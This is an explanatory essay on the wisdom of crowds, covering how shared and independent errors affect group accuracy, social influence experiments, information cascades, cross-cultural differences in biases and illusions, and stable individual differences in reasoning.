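The best-known example of a wise crowd comes from an English livestock show in 1906, where people guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter. The scientist Francis Galton collected about 800 of the guesses, and their mean was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Most crowds do much worse. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports that recent large analyses of professional forecasts suggest a simple average or median is often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster. People may believe crowds are reliably wise partly because striking successes like Galton's get attention.

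One of these analyses, Reia and Fontanari's *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), used the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which also supplied Mannes and colleagues' economic data. The crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasts were more spread out. This is consistent with the identity in which the group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, because an unpredictable quarter can both spread the forecasts out and make all of them worse. But the result means that a wide range of opinions is a poor sign that errors are cancelling.

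Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022), in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, point out that people's estimates are usually skewed to one side, which they take as strong evidence of bias. Since the amount of skew doesn't predict the crowd's error, they conclude that cancelling errors cannot be the general explanation of crowd wisdom. The argument seems too quick, because skew and shared error are different things. The casino guesses, for example, were heavily skewed every year. On a logarithmic scale they were close to symmetrical, but the center of that distribution was still far too high in 2015.

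Douven cites recent work which found that human groups with less correlated probability judgements were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for the average accuracy of their members. So people's errors do cancel to some extent, though usually much less than they would if they were independent.

### Misleading questions and the "surprisingly popular" answer

On a misleading question, most people independently choose the same wrong answer. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. A large majority isn't a reliable sign that the crowd has avoided this kind of mistake. *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions* (Lee and Lee, 2017) found many different relationships between the size of a majority and its accuracy across nine domains.

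Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way around the problem in 2017. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how other people will answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

Suppose that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were Pennsylvania's capital, and that 65% say yes even though it isn't. If respondents understand this pattern, someone who is certain that Philadelphia is the capital predicts 95% yes, someone who knows about Harrisburg predicts 65%, and someone who is unsure predicts a figure in between. The average prediction is therefore above 65% as long as anybody is unsure or mistaken. Since the actual vote is 65% yes, "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method chooses it even though most people voted yes.

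Methods other than voting can therefore sometimes correct a shared error if some members of the group don't share it. But the "surprisingly popular" method fails if nobody has any evidence for the right answer. If 80% of people would say yes whatever the truth was, and everybody knew this, their predictions would match the vote, so no answer would be surprisingly popular.

The "surprisingly popular" method can also choose a false answer if people misjudge how common a belief is. Suppose that 15% of people believe a medical myth and predict that 20% will agree with them, while everyone else predicts that only 3% believe it. The average prediction is about 6%. Because the myth is more popular than predicted, the method would select it over the correct answer that 85% gave. To avoid this error, the people who know better have to know roughly how common the myth is.

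### One person asked repeatedly

The nearest human equivalent to copies of one AI is a person who answers the same question more than once. In 2008, the psychologists Vul and Pashler reported that the average of a person's two guesses tends to be more accurate than either guess. Researchers call this gain "the crowd within", and Vul and Pashler found that it is larger if the person waits before guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig found in 2009 that it also helps if people consider why their first guess might be wrong and then guess again from different assumptions.

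The casino contests allowed a much larger test, because about 60,000 people a year submitted more than one guess. The analysis by van Dolder and van den Assem divides each error into three parts:

- the error that the whole crowd shares
- a lasting bias peculiar to the person
- random noise that differs from one guess to the next

Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging different people's guesses also reduces their personal biases. Neither affects the crowd's shared error. Let b be the variance of the personal biases and s the variance of the noise. Averaging endless guesses from one person leaves a variance of b, while averaging one guess from each of T people leaves (b + s)/T. The two are equal when T = 1 + s/b. The researchers found that b was about twice s, so averaging endless guesses from one person is about as accurate as averaging single guesses from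 one and a half people.

Across years and samples, five guesses from one person were worth an estimated 1.44 to 1.66 different people, ten were worth 1.63 to 1.96, and an unlimited number would be worth 1.59 to 2.06. Some of this benefit came from learning, since later guesses tended to be better. When the researchers averaged the guesses in random order to remove that effect, the figures fell to 1.34–1.41 for five guesses, 1.43–1.49 for ten, and 1.46–1.57 for an unlimited number.

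The noise in a person's guesses resembles random sampling in a language model, and the lasting bias resembles the tendencies fixed in its weights. But how many people it would take to match a thousand copies depends on the model's own ratio of noise to bias, which has to be measured separately. A person's state of mind also changes between guesses in ways that have no exact equivalent in copies with fixed weights and identical contexts.

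At the casino, two guesses from the same person agreed less when more time had passed between them. When people entered their first two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16% to 18%. When several weeks had passed, the correlation was about 0.5, and after more than five weeks averaging reduced the squared error by about 30%. Even with typical gaps of more than six days, averaging unlimited guesses from one person would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.94 to 2.48 people, or 1.65 to 1.75 without the benefit of learning. The players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed from the rest. A preregistered replication of the earlier laboratory work had found no benefit from waiting.

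Gaertig and Simmons (2021) concluded in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* that whether averaging one's own guesses helps depends on the thought process behind the second guess.

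## What happens to a group's errors when people hear each other

Most of the people in the previous section answered alone. Colleagues, jurors and scientists usually know what others think before they settle on an answer, and they tend to move towards those views. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six earlier experiments. In each trial, one group worked on one question. After people communicated, their estimates were closer together in 90% of the trials and further apart in 9%.

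Whether the group's average improves depends on who revises their estimate. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and their first average is 120. They then see each other's estimates, and anyone who revises moves halfway to 120.

| Who revises | Estimates | Group average | Members' average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 90, 120, 150 | 120 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
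| Everyone | 105, 120, 135 | 120 | 550 | 150 | 400 |
| Everyone except the most accurate | 90, 120, 135 | 115 | 575 | 350 | 225 |
| Everyone except the least accurate | 105, 120, 150 | 125 | 975 | 350 | 625 |

When everyone revises, the members become much more accurate but the group's average doesn't change. Pilgrim and Becker explain this by applying the identity for squared errors before and after people communicate. The change in the members' average squared error equals the change in the group's squared error plus the change in variance. If the variance falls and the group's average stays the same, the members must become more accurate on average.

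The group's average improves when the most accurate person holds firm and gets worse when the least accurate person does. Even when it gets worse, the members are slightly more accurate on average than they were alone. Pilgrim and Becker found the same pattern in the experiments. People who revised their answers usually improved, and in most conditions they did so even when their group's average got worse. This was also true of people who had been unusually accurate on other questions.

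### The Zurich experiment and its critics

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. On two they saw the group's average after each round, and on the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates.

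A few guesses were enormous, so the researchers used the geometric mean as the group's answer. The geometric mean of all the students' first guesses was too low on every question, by 12% to 55%. Seeing other people's guesses greatly reduced the spread of the guesses but hardly changed the error of the geometric mean.

Despite the paper's title, the group's accuracy rose slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which drew some enormous guesses. Those guesses made the ordinary average far too high, so seeing it pulled the typical low guess up towards the truth.

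Social influence made the groups less useful to somebody asking them for advice. The researchers counted how many of each group's 12 estimates were above the true value and how many were below, and took the smaller number as the group's score. A group whose estimates were evenly split would score 6, and a group whose estimates were all too low would score 0. Social influence reduced the score by about one. It also made the students more confident, so an outsider would have seen confident people agreeing more closely on answers that were no better.

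In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) pointed out that the individual students' estimates had improved. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) answered that this follows from the identity when the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same. They called the result "collective tunnel vision".

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, later reanalyzed the Zurich data with different statistical tests and concluded that social influence had helped. In their own experiment, groups of 8 to 10 students discussed 16 questions online for 90 seconds each. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. Confidence did not rise consistently.

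Gürçay and colleagues conclude that the benefits of sharing information outweighed the harm from making people's errors more dependent on one another. But their main accuracy tests compare the errors of individuals, which tend to fall whenever people's estimates converge. Both sides can be right because they mostly measured different things. The students in Zurich became more accurate individually without their groups becoming more accurate.

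### Who has the most influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether the pattern of contact matters. They randomly assigned people to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition. In the decentralized networks, everyone saw the estimates of the same number of people. In the centralized networks, one person was the hub and each of the others saw only that person's estimate, according to *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which reanalyzes the data.

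The participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food. Group averages became reliably more accurate in the decentralized networks, even though individual estimates grew more alike. Centralized networks undermined the groups' accuracy.

Pilgrim and Becker's account of influence suggests why. In a decentralized network, everyone has an equally large audience, so people gain extra influence only by revising their estimates less than others do. More accurate people tend to give less weight to what others think, so they revise less and pull the average towards the truth. In a hub-and-spoke network, the person at the hub has a large influence whether or not they are accurate.

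Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralization can reverse depending on the group's first estimates. Evenly spread influence worked better when those estimates roughly followed a bell curve, but centralized influence worked better when a few guesses were extremely high. Centola's (2022) claim in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* that centralization is the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd therefore looks too simple.

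This happens because a few wild guesses can dominate a plain average, and a randomly chosen central person is unlikely to have made one of them. Most of the tasks had lopsided estimates of this kind. But part of this advantage probably comes from using a plain average, since a median would also limit the damage from wild guesses without giving anyone extra influence.

A single early opinion can also have a lasting effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social influence bias* by planting votes at random on a social news website where users vote posts up or down. A planted positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users corrected planted negative votes. Ratings of this kind have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't measure error directly. But because the votes were placed at random, better posts can't explain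 the 25% increase.

### Information cascades

A group can also settle on a wrong answer even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how this happens when people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. In an information cascade, the earlier choices outweigh what any one person knows privately, so everyone rationally copies them.

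Suppose either restaurant A or restaurant B is better, with equal probability at first. Everybody has a private tip, and each tip independently has a 70% chance of being right. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own tip.

1. The first person's tip says A, so that person goes to A.
2. The second person's tip also says A, so the second person goes to A as well.
3. The third person's tip says B. From the choices of the first two, the third person can infer two tips for A. The odds in favor of A are therefore (0.7/0.3)² × (0.3/0.7), or 7 to 3. A is still 70% likely to be better, and the third person goes there despite the tip.

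The third person would have chosen A with either tip, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also goes to A. The same is true of everyone who comes later, so their choices add no information, however long the queue gets.

There is a 49% chance that the first two tips are both right and a 9% chance that both are wrong. If they conflict, they cancel out and the next person starts afresh. The crowd therefore has a 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, chance of ending up at the worse restaurant. This cascade makes a crowd of any size about as reliable as a majority vote among five people. If 101 people voted privately according to their tips, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

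The tips in this example are fully independent, so the shared error comes entirely from how people learn about each other. If the third person had said "my tip was for B", the fourth could have taken it into account. A cascade rests on very little evidence, so a small amount of new public information can overturn it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review thirty years of research in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* and note that learning from others can combine information efficiently, but that a cascade can block learning completely.

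### Discussion that reduces a shared error

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a live event. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

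In the 280 groups with complete data, averaging the agreed answers of just four groups gave an error 49% smaller than averaging all 1,400 members' first answers. The agreed answers of one or two groups, however, were no better than the average of their own members' first answers. Answering a second time doesn't by itself explain the gain, because on questions the groups had not discussed, combining second answers instead of first answers reduced the error by less than 3%.

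Discussion seems to have reduced the shared error. The agreed answers were less biased than the average of the members' first answers, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03). They were also more accurate than the answers produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident member. In a laboratory replication with 100 people, participants said sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

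Discussion also brought the opinions of people in the same group closer together, but it increased the differences between groups. Combining revised answers from people in different groups was therefore more useful than combining answers from people who had talked to each other. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers. The results come from four discussed questions, so it is uncertain how far they generalize, but they favor dividing a crowd into many separate small groups over letting everyone hear everyone else.

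### When talk helps

The evidence suggests that discussion helps most when better-informed people change their minds less. Gürçay and colleagues found that the most accurate member of a group moved less than the others on 12 of the 16 questions, while the least accurate moved more on all 16. These results overstate how well people recognize who is right, because somebody with a wild guess has further to move towards the group than somebody already close to it, even if neither knows who is better informed.

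People can also follow the right person if someone tells them who that is. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment in which a crowd's guesses got worse when people saw random information about other guesses, but improved when the researcher, King, showed them the best guess so far. King could pick the best guess only because he knew the answer, which a real committee usually doesn't.

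Discussion is also less likely to make a group less accurate when nobody dominates it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the Delphi method, a moderator tries to prevent such dominance by collecting anonymous estimates and reasons, sharing them with the group and asking for revisions over several rounds. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright in which the method generally did better than both isolated individuals and ordinary discussion.

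It also helps if the person with the correct answer can show that it is correct, an idea Gürçay and colleagues credit to Laughlin and Ellis's 1986 work on groups solving mathematical problems. A member who finds a valid proof can convince everyone else, so the group needs only one person who doesn't share the error. Nobody can give such a proof for a forecast of next year's inflation.

A group may settle on a wrong answer even when the right one can be proved. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes experiments in which groups easily went wrong on questions that people can answer by logic but that suggest a compelling wrong answer. People who admitted at first that they were unsure learned more than people who had confidently given the wrong answer. A proof helps only if people are willing to look for it, and they have little reason to look when a large majority is confident.

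### Independence in real institutions

Lorenz and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain truly independent opinions in society, because people belong to social networks and influence each other. Colleagues who talk to each other are therefore at most as independent as the isolated people researchers measure. On most of the tasks in the previous section, ten isolated people were worth only one to three independent judges, and ten colleagues who had already compared their views would usually be worth fewer.

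But lower independence doesn't have to mean lower accuracy. In the opening example, when everyone moves halfway towards the average, the share of the members' squared error that averaging can't remove rises from 40% to 73%, but the group's answer is as accurate as before. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters on the same team were wrong together slightly more often. Yet Gürçay and colleagues report that teams in a geopolitical forecasting tournament were more accurate than people working alone, because members shared information and corrected each other's obvious errors.

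Comparing isolated people with isolated copies of an AI model measures only how different their errors are at the start. It leaves out what people gain or lose by talking, and copies can exchange arguments too. An institution that wants its members' errors to stay different needs to take steps such as collecting written judgements before a meeting or having separate panels work on the same question.

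## Which biases are shared across cultures and which vary

Separate panels and written judgements stop people's errors from growing more alike, but they can't create differences that didn't already exist. An organization might recruit from several cultures to find people who err differently. Whether this works for a given bias depends on whether people everywhere have it, whether its strength varies between cultures, and whether it runs in the opposite direction in any of them.

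Suppose people in culture A guess 30 too high on average, and half the members of a large group are from culture A and half are from culture B.

| Average error in culture B | Average error of the mixed group |
|---|---|
| 30 too high | 30 too high |
| 10 too high | 20 too high |
| 10 too low | 10 too high |
| 30 too low | 0 |

If cultures A and B have the same bias, mixing them does not reduce it. If B has a weaker version of it, a mixed group does better than A alone, but B alone does better still. A difference in size is mainly a reason to ask people from B. Mixing is still useful as insurance when nobody knows which culture is less biased, or when the less biased members can persuade the others. Averaging their answers can be more accurate than either culture alone only when their biases run in opposite directions. For example, if A's error is 30 too high and B's is 10 too low, a group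 with three people from B for each person from A would have no average error.

### Choices about risk and money

Much of the cross-cultural evidence concerns prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to *Risk Attitude in the DuLong Minority Ethnicity of China*, the theory predicts that people avoid risk when they face a likely gain or an unlikely loss, and take risks when they face an unlikely gain or a likely loss. In 2020, a team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated Kahneman and Tversky's original choice problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the items, although some effects were weaker.

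*Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk* supports the same conclusion with a smaller experiment, in which 117 people in China, Iran and the United Kingdom played a wheel-of-fortune game. In all six samples, the model that best explained people's choices included the regret they expected to feel. But each sample had only about 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed differences in how strongly expected regret affected choices.

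In a much larger study, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Anyone who took the $500 next saw the same choice with $600 in a year, and after that with $750. In other countries, the sums were a similar share of local household income. All the choices were hypothetical.

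Each participant's answers produced a score from 0 to 19, where a higher score means a stronger preference for receiving money early and paying late. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. If scores in each country roughly follow a bell curve, a random Argentine participant would score higher than a random Japanese participant about 92% of the time. But these two countries are the extremes, and differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation in scores. People in every country tended to prefer money now, though the strength of that tendency varied.

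Preferring a smaller sum now to a larger one later can be reasonable, especially where prices are rising fast. Ruggeri and colleagues found that this preference was stronger in countries with high inflation, and they consider it rational in bad financial circumstances. They also looked for inconsistent choices, which are closer to errors. One is gain–loss asymmetry, in which a person gives less weight to future gains than to future payments. For example, the person would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year.

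About 40% of participants showed this asymmetry, and it was the most common inconsistency in 49 of the 61 countries. Country explained only 2% to 8% of the variation in the inconsistencies, and 46% of participants overall showed none of them. A bias can therefore exist in every country while many people in each country don't have it. A group that needs someone without a particular inconsistency can probably find that person in its own country.

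It's unclear how much of the variation between countries comes from culture. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes Wang and colleagues' survey of students in 45 countries, which found that discounting varied widely but had little or no relation to income, inflation or interest rates. It was more closely related to cultural attitudes towards time. This conflicts with what Ruggeri and colleagues found, perhaps because Wang's participants outside the West were students of economics or business, who may be less exposed to local hardship. The cause matters for recruitment, since someone who discounts the future because of high inflation at home may do so less after a few years in a country with stable prices.

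National differences in patience seem to be real. *Universal time preference* combines several international studies into one index of patience, which correlates at 0.82 to 0.90 with the measures of patience in two large surveys. The index seems to draw on the same surveys, which probably explains some of the agreement.

### How unusual psychology's participants are

In 2010, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that psychology relied too heavily on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and that these people are often unusual compared with the rest of humanity. If so, a bias that textbooks treat as universal might be specific to certain cultures, and people from other cultures could help correct it.

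Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many labs 2*, tested how much psychological findings depend on who takes part. They repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated by the usual statistical standard. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

Eleven of the effects varied between samples more than expected by chance, but the variation was usually slight. For nine effects, the standard deviation between samples was around 0.1, and it exceeded 0.2 for only one. If an effect averages 0.6 and has a standard deviation of 0.1 between samples, about 95% of samples will have a true effect between 0.4 and 0.8. Nearly all samples would then show the bias, at roughly similar strength.

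The study also gives some evidence against biases reversing direction from place to place. If a bias did reverse, its results would average near zero but differ greatly between samples. Only one of the effects that averaged near zero varied significantly between samples. Comparisons between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures also found little difference.

These results weaken the view that most biases are local habits, but they have two limits. Almost half of the findings failed to replicate, and an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't vary much between cultures. The studies also took place in laboratories or online, so the less WEIRD samples probably included few people without formal schooling or internet access.

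The psychologist Richard Nisbett has argued for a deeper cultural difference, in which Westerners tend to think analytically, focusing on separate objects and their categories, while East Asians tend to think holistically, paying more attention to context and relationships. In 2003, Kitayama and colleagues tested this by showing people a line inside a square and asking them to redraw it in a square of a different size. Americans did better when they had to match the line's actual length, and Japanese participants did better when they had to keep it in proportion to the square.

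A group could use such a difference, because each side is better at a task the other finds harder. However, attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, and *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) lists the influence of culture on cognitive style among the questions psychologists still debate.

Research has found that the degree of overconfidence varies across cultures. In studies by Yates and colleagues from the late 1980s onwards, people answered general-knowledge questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Chinese participants were typically more overconfident than Americans, while Japanese participants were not. Adding Americans to a Chinese panel might therefore make its confidence more realistic, but the panel would probably still be overconfident, because the Americans also tended to overestimate how often they were right.

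### The dispute over the Müller-Lyer illusion

Visual illusions are a good test of cultural differences because they often have a right answer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line whose ends fork outwards like a Y looks longer than a line of the same length with arrowheads at its ends.

In the 1960s, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits reported how nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies saw the Müller-Lyer illusion. American students were highly susceptible, but the San, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see it. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the illusion's fins as the corners of rooms and houses. Henrich and colleagues made this one of their main examples of cultural variation. If they are right, an American panel measuring lines by eye would benefit from having San members.

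Amir and Firestone argue that culture almost certainly doesn't create the illusion. They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Guppies behave as though they see the illusion, even after growing up in a tank with gravel, plants and transparent walls.
- In photographs of natural scenes, shapes like the line with outward fins tend to come from physically longer objects. Scenes with buildings show the same tendency, to about the same degree.
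- The illusion also works with curves or dots in place of the fins.
- Blindfolded people experience it when they trace raised lines with a finger, and it is about as strong by touch as by sight. People blind from birth experience it too.
- Nine children in northern India, all born with dense cataracts, saw the illusion in every version of the test within hours of uncovering an eye after surgery.

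Amir and Firestone also find serious problems in the older data. In research Rivers published in 1905, the Urali and Sholaga peoples of India, who lived in thatched huts in the jungle, were more susceptible to the illusion than English participants. In a 1970 study, rural Xhosa participants in South Africa were more susceptible than urban ones. Segall and colleagues excluded people who gave inconsistent answers, which removed more than half of the sample in some societies. They acknowledged that including everyone would have moved their Zulu sample closer to the Western ones. One of their testers admitted feeling an urge to correct people who gave unexpected answers.

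Amir and Firestone make a strong case that people don't need to grow up among carpentered corners to see the illusion. Their evidence that it is equally strong everywhere is weaker. In 2022, Henrich and colleagues objected that the study of the nine children was tiny and used a crude measure. The small sample isn't a serious problem, because nine children choosing at random would all pick the predicted line only once in 512 times. But the objection about the measure is fair, because the test showed that the children saw the illusion but gave little information about how strongly they saw it. The direction of the error is therefore probably shared across cultures, while its size may still vary.

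Newer experiments in Namibia suggest larger cultural differences. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* responds to Amir and Firestone with results on several illusions, tested in UK and US cities, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages. It reports profound differences, including in the café wall illusion, where straight parallel lines between rows of offset tiles look slanted. Other researchers have found that the Himba, a seminomadic people in northern Namibia, are less susceptible than British people to the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller when larger circles surround it. The Himba could therefore correct British people's errors on this illusion.

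Perception of the Coffer illusion, an image that contains both rectangles and circles, varies sharply across cultures. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants in the US and UK saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. Neither answer is wrong. But if the task were to list everything in the picture, one person from each group would probably finish sooner than two people from the same group by combining what they notice, as in Hong and Page's search problems.

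### Differences within and between countries

Most organizations recruit from populations that are much more alike than Himba villagers and Londoners. The best data on how ordinary populations differ come from the Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). It covers representative samples from 76 countries, 80,000 people in total. The questions measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favors and punishing unfairness). In one question, people chose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a fixed prize.

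Differences between countries accounted for only 7.0% (punishing unfairness) to 13.5% (patience) of the variation in these traits. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

This is compatible with another of the survey's results, that about 80% of comparisons between two countries showed a statistically significant difference, because a significant difference could still be small. Most countries had around 1,000 participants, so a gap of about 0.12 standard deviations would be enough for significance. With a gap that small, a random person from the country with the higher average would outscore a random person from the other only about 53% of the time.

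Some of the variation within countries is survey noise, since the same person may answer differently a week later. This noise inflates the differences between individuals and makes the share of variation between countries look smaller. Falk and colleagues note that repeated measurements of such traits typically have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for this would raise the typical share between countries from about 10% to between 17% and 20%. They are confident that the true figure is below 50%.

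To see what these figures mean for recruitment, suppose a trait like patience pushes people's judgements up or down, and individual judgements worldwide have a variance of 100, with 10 of it between countries and 90 within them. The table shows the expected squared error of a group's average judgement, first when the world's average is correct and then when everyone shares a bias of 10.

| Group size | One country, no worldwide bias | All different countries, no worldwide bias | One country, worldwide bias of 10 | All different countries, worldwide bias of 10 |
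|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 33 | 140 | 133 |
| 10 | 19 | 10 | 119 | 110 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 111 | 101 |

Recruiting a committee of three from different countries instead of one reduces its squared error by only 17%, even with no worldwide bias, because most of the committee's error is individual. In a group of a hundred from one country, individual errors mostly average out, and nearly all the remaining error is shared by people from that country. Recruiting from a hundred countries instead therefore removes about 91% of the squared error.

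If a bias is worldwide, however, the group of a hundred gains only about 9% from recruiting internationally, because most of its error is common to every country. The large replications suggest that many biases are shared worldwide, though their strength varies between countries.

Assuming no worldwide bias, the squared error of a one-country panel of ten would be 28 instead of 19 if 20% of the variation lies between countries. Recruiting internationally would then help more. However, the survey measures preferences, and two people can differ in patience while making the same mistakes about facts. The inconsistencies that Ruggeri and colleagues measured are closer to errors, and their figures of 2% to 8% suggest a smaller benefit.

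A recruiter who wants a particular trait would also do better to measure it than to infer it from nationality. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of later work by Falk, Becker and others, notes that wealthier people within a country are often more willing to take risks, yet people in more developed countries are often less willing on average. Someone who knew only the pattern between countries could easily misjudge an individual.

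### How much of this variation institutions use

Institutions usually hire people for certain qualifications rather than at random from a country's population, and similar people tend to get those qualifications in many countries. Falk and colleagues found, for example, that patient people have more education, and that the links between preferences and outcomes like education are similar almost everywhere.

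Suppose education and patience have a correlation of 0.3, and an international agency hires only from the most educated 10% of people in each country. If both traits follow a bell curve, its staff will on average be about half a standard deviation more patient than the people of their home countries. But the spread of patience among staff from the same country will be only about 4% narrower than in that country's population. The agency may therefore seem diverse from inside, even though its average judgement leans towards patience. Hiring from more countries won't remove that lean if the agency selects staff the same way in all of them.

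Selection also leaves out the people who differ most in the vision experiments. An agency that requires a degree for many of its jobs might employ staff from 60 countries and still have nobody who grew up in a remote village with little schooling. The Namibian results give little reason to expect colleagues who all grew up in cities to perceive things differently from one another.

The number of nationalities in an institution is therefore a poor measure of how much useful variation it has. A better check would be to ask its staff and a sample of the public the same questions with known answers, and see whether the staff's errors are as varied and as evenly balanced around the truth as the public's.

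## Stable differences between people in how well and how they reason

People in the same country differ widely in traits such as patience. But to correct each other's mistakes, group members need stable differences in how they reason. Psychologists look for these differences using problems that have a right answer and a tempting wrong one.

### Tests of reasoning

The shortest well-known test is the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In the most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Another question is how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole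 lake in 48 days. Many people say 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

Frederick gave the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) to 3,428 people, mostly American students. A third got every question wrong and 17% got all three right. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that the questions also require numerical ability, so a low score doesn't always mean somebody failed to reflect. Still, *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* reports that CRT scores predict performance on other reasoning problems even after researchers control for intelligence.

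The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used larger sets of such problems. A typical one describes a woman named Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist. People decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The seven parts of the Adult Decision-Making Competence scale (Bruine de Bruin et al., 2007) cover skills such as applying decision rules, judging how much one knows and ignoring money already spent. People who scored badly reported more of the misfortunes that tend to follow from poor decisions, according to *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021).

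### How stable the differences are

Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) are fairly stable. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) cites an analysis of more than 3,000 people who took the test at least twice, typically about seven months apart. Their first and last scores correlated at 0.81. In another experiment, 62 people answered 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem. Thirty-eight were wrong from start to finish, 14 were right throughout, and only 10 improved.

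Memory may account for some of this stability. Woike gave some online workers an easier version in which the bat costs $1, so the ball costs 10 cents. About 13% answered 5 cents, the solution to the famous version. These people had completed far more online tasks than those who answered correctly.

Other tests are less stable. Berthet reports correlations of about 0.50 between first and second attempts at the parts of the Decision-Making Competence scale. Scores that combine many biases, with one question for each, have been even less reliable. Their internal consistency (roughly, how much people who do well on one question also do well on the others) was 0.48 for one set of 15 tasks, and 0.37 and 0.23 for two versions of a 13-task survey. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) also found that the biases grouped differently in the two versions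 of that survey, although both were supposed to measure the same things.

Poor tests can hide real differences between people. On a test with one framing question, a lapse of attention can make a careful reasoner look careless, and the score will then predict little about that person's next answer. Longer tests reduce this problem. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, which reviews 108 studies and lists 41 biases, reports that reliability is usually above the accepted standard of 0.70 where researchers have estimated it, though it is often low for framing and sunk costs. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman measured 25 biases in a nationally representative American sample, then again three years later. People's rankings were moderately stable, and much more stable after correction for measurement error.

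### One ability or many

In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested seven biases in 243 undergraduates and considered a single factor implausible. If one ability did protect people from every bias, a group would need only one member who had plenty of it. They extracted two factors from the scores but doubted that even these were robust. The biases' correlations with intelligence and with the Cognitive Reflection Test were below 0.25.

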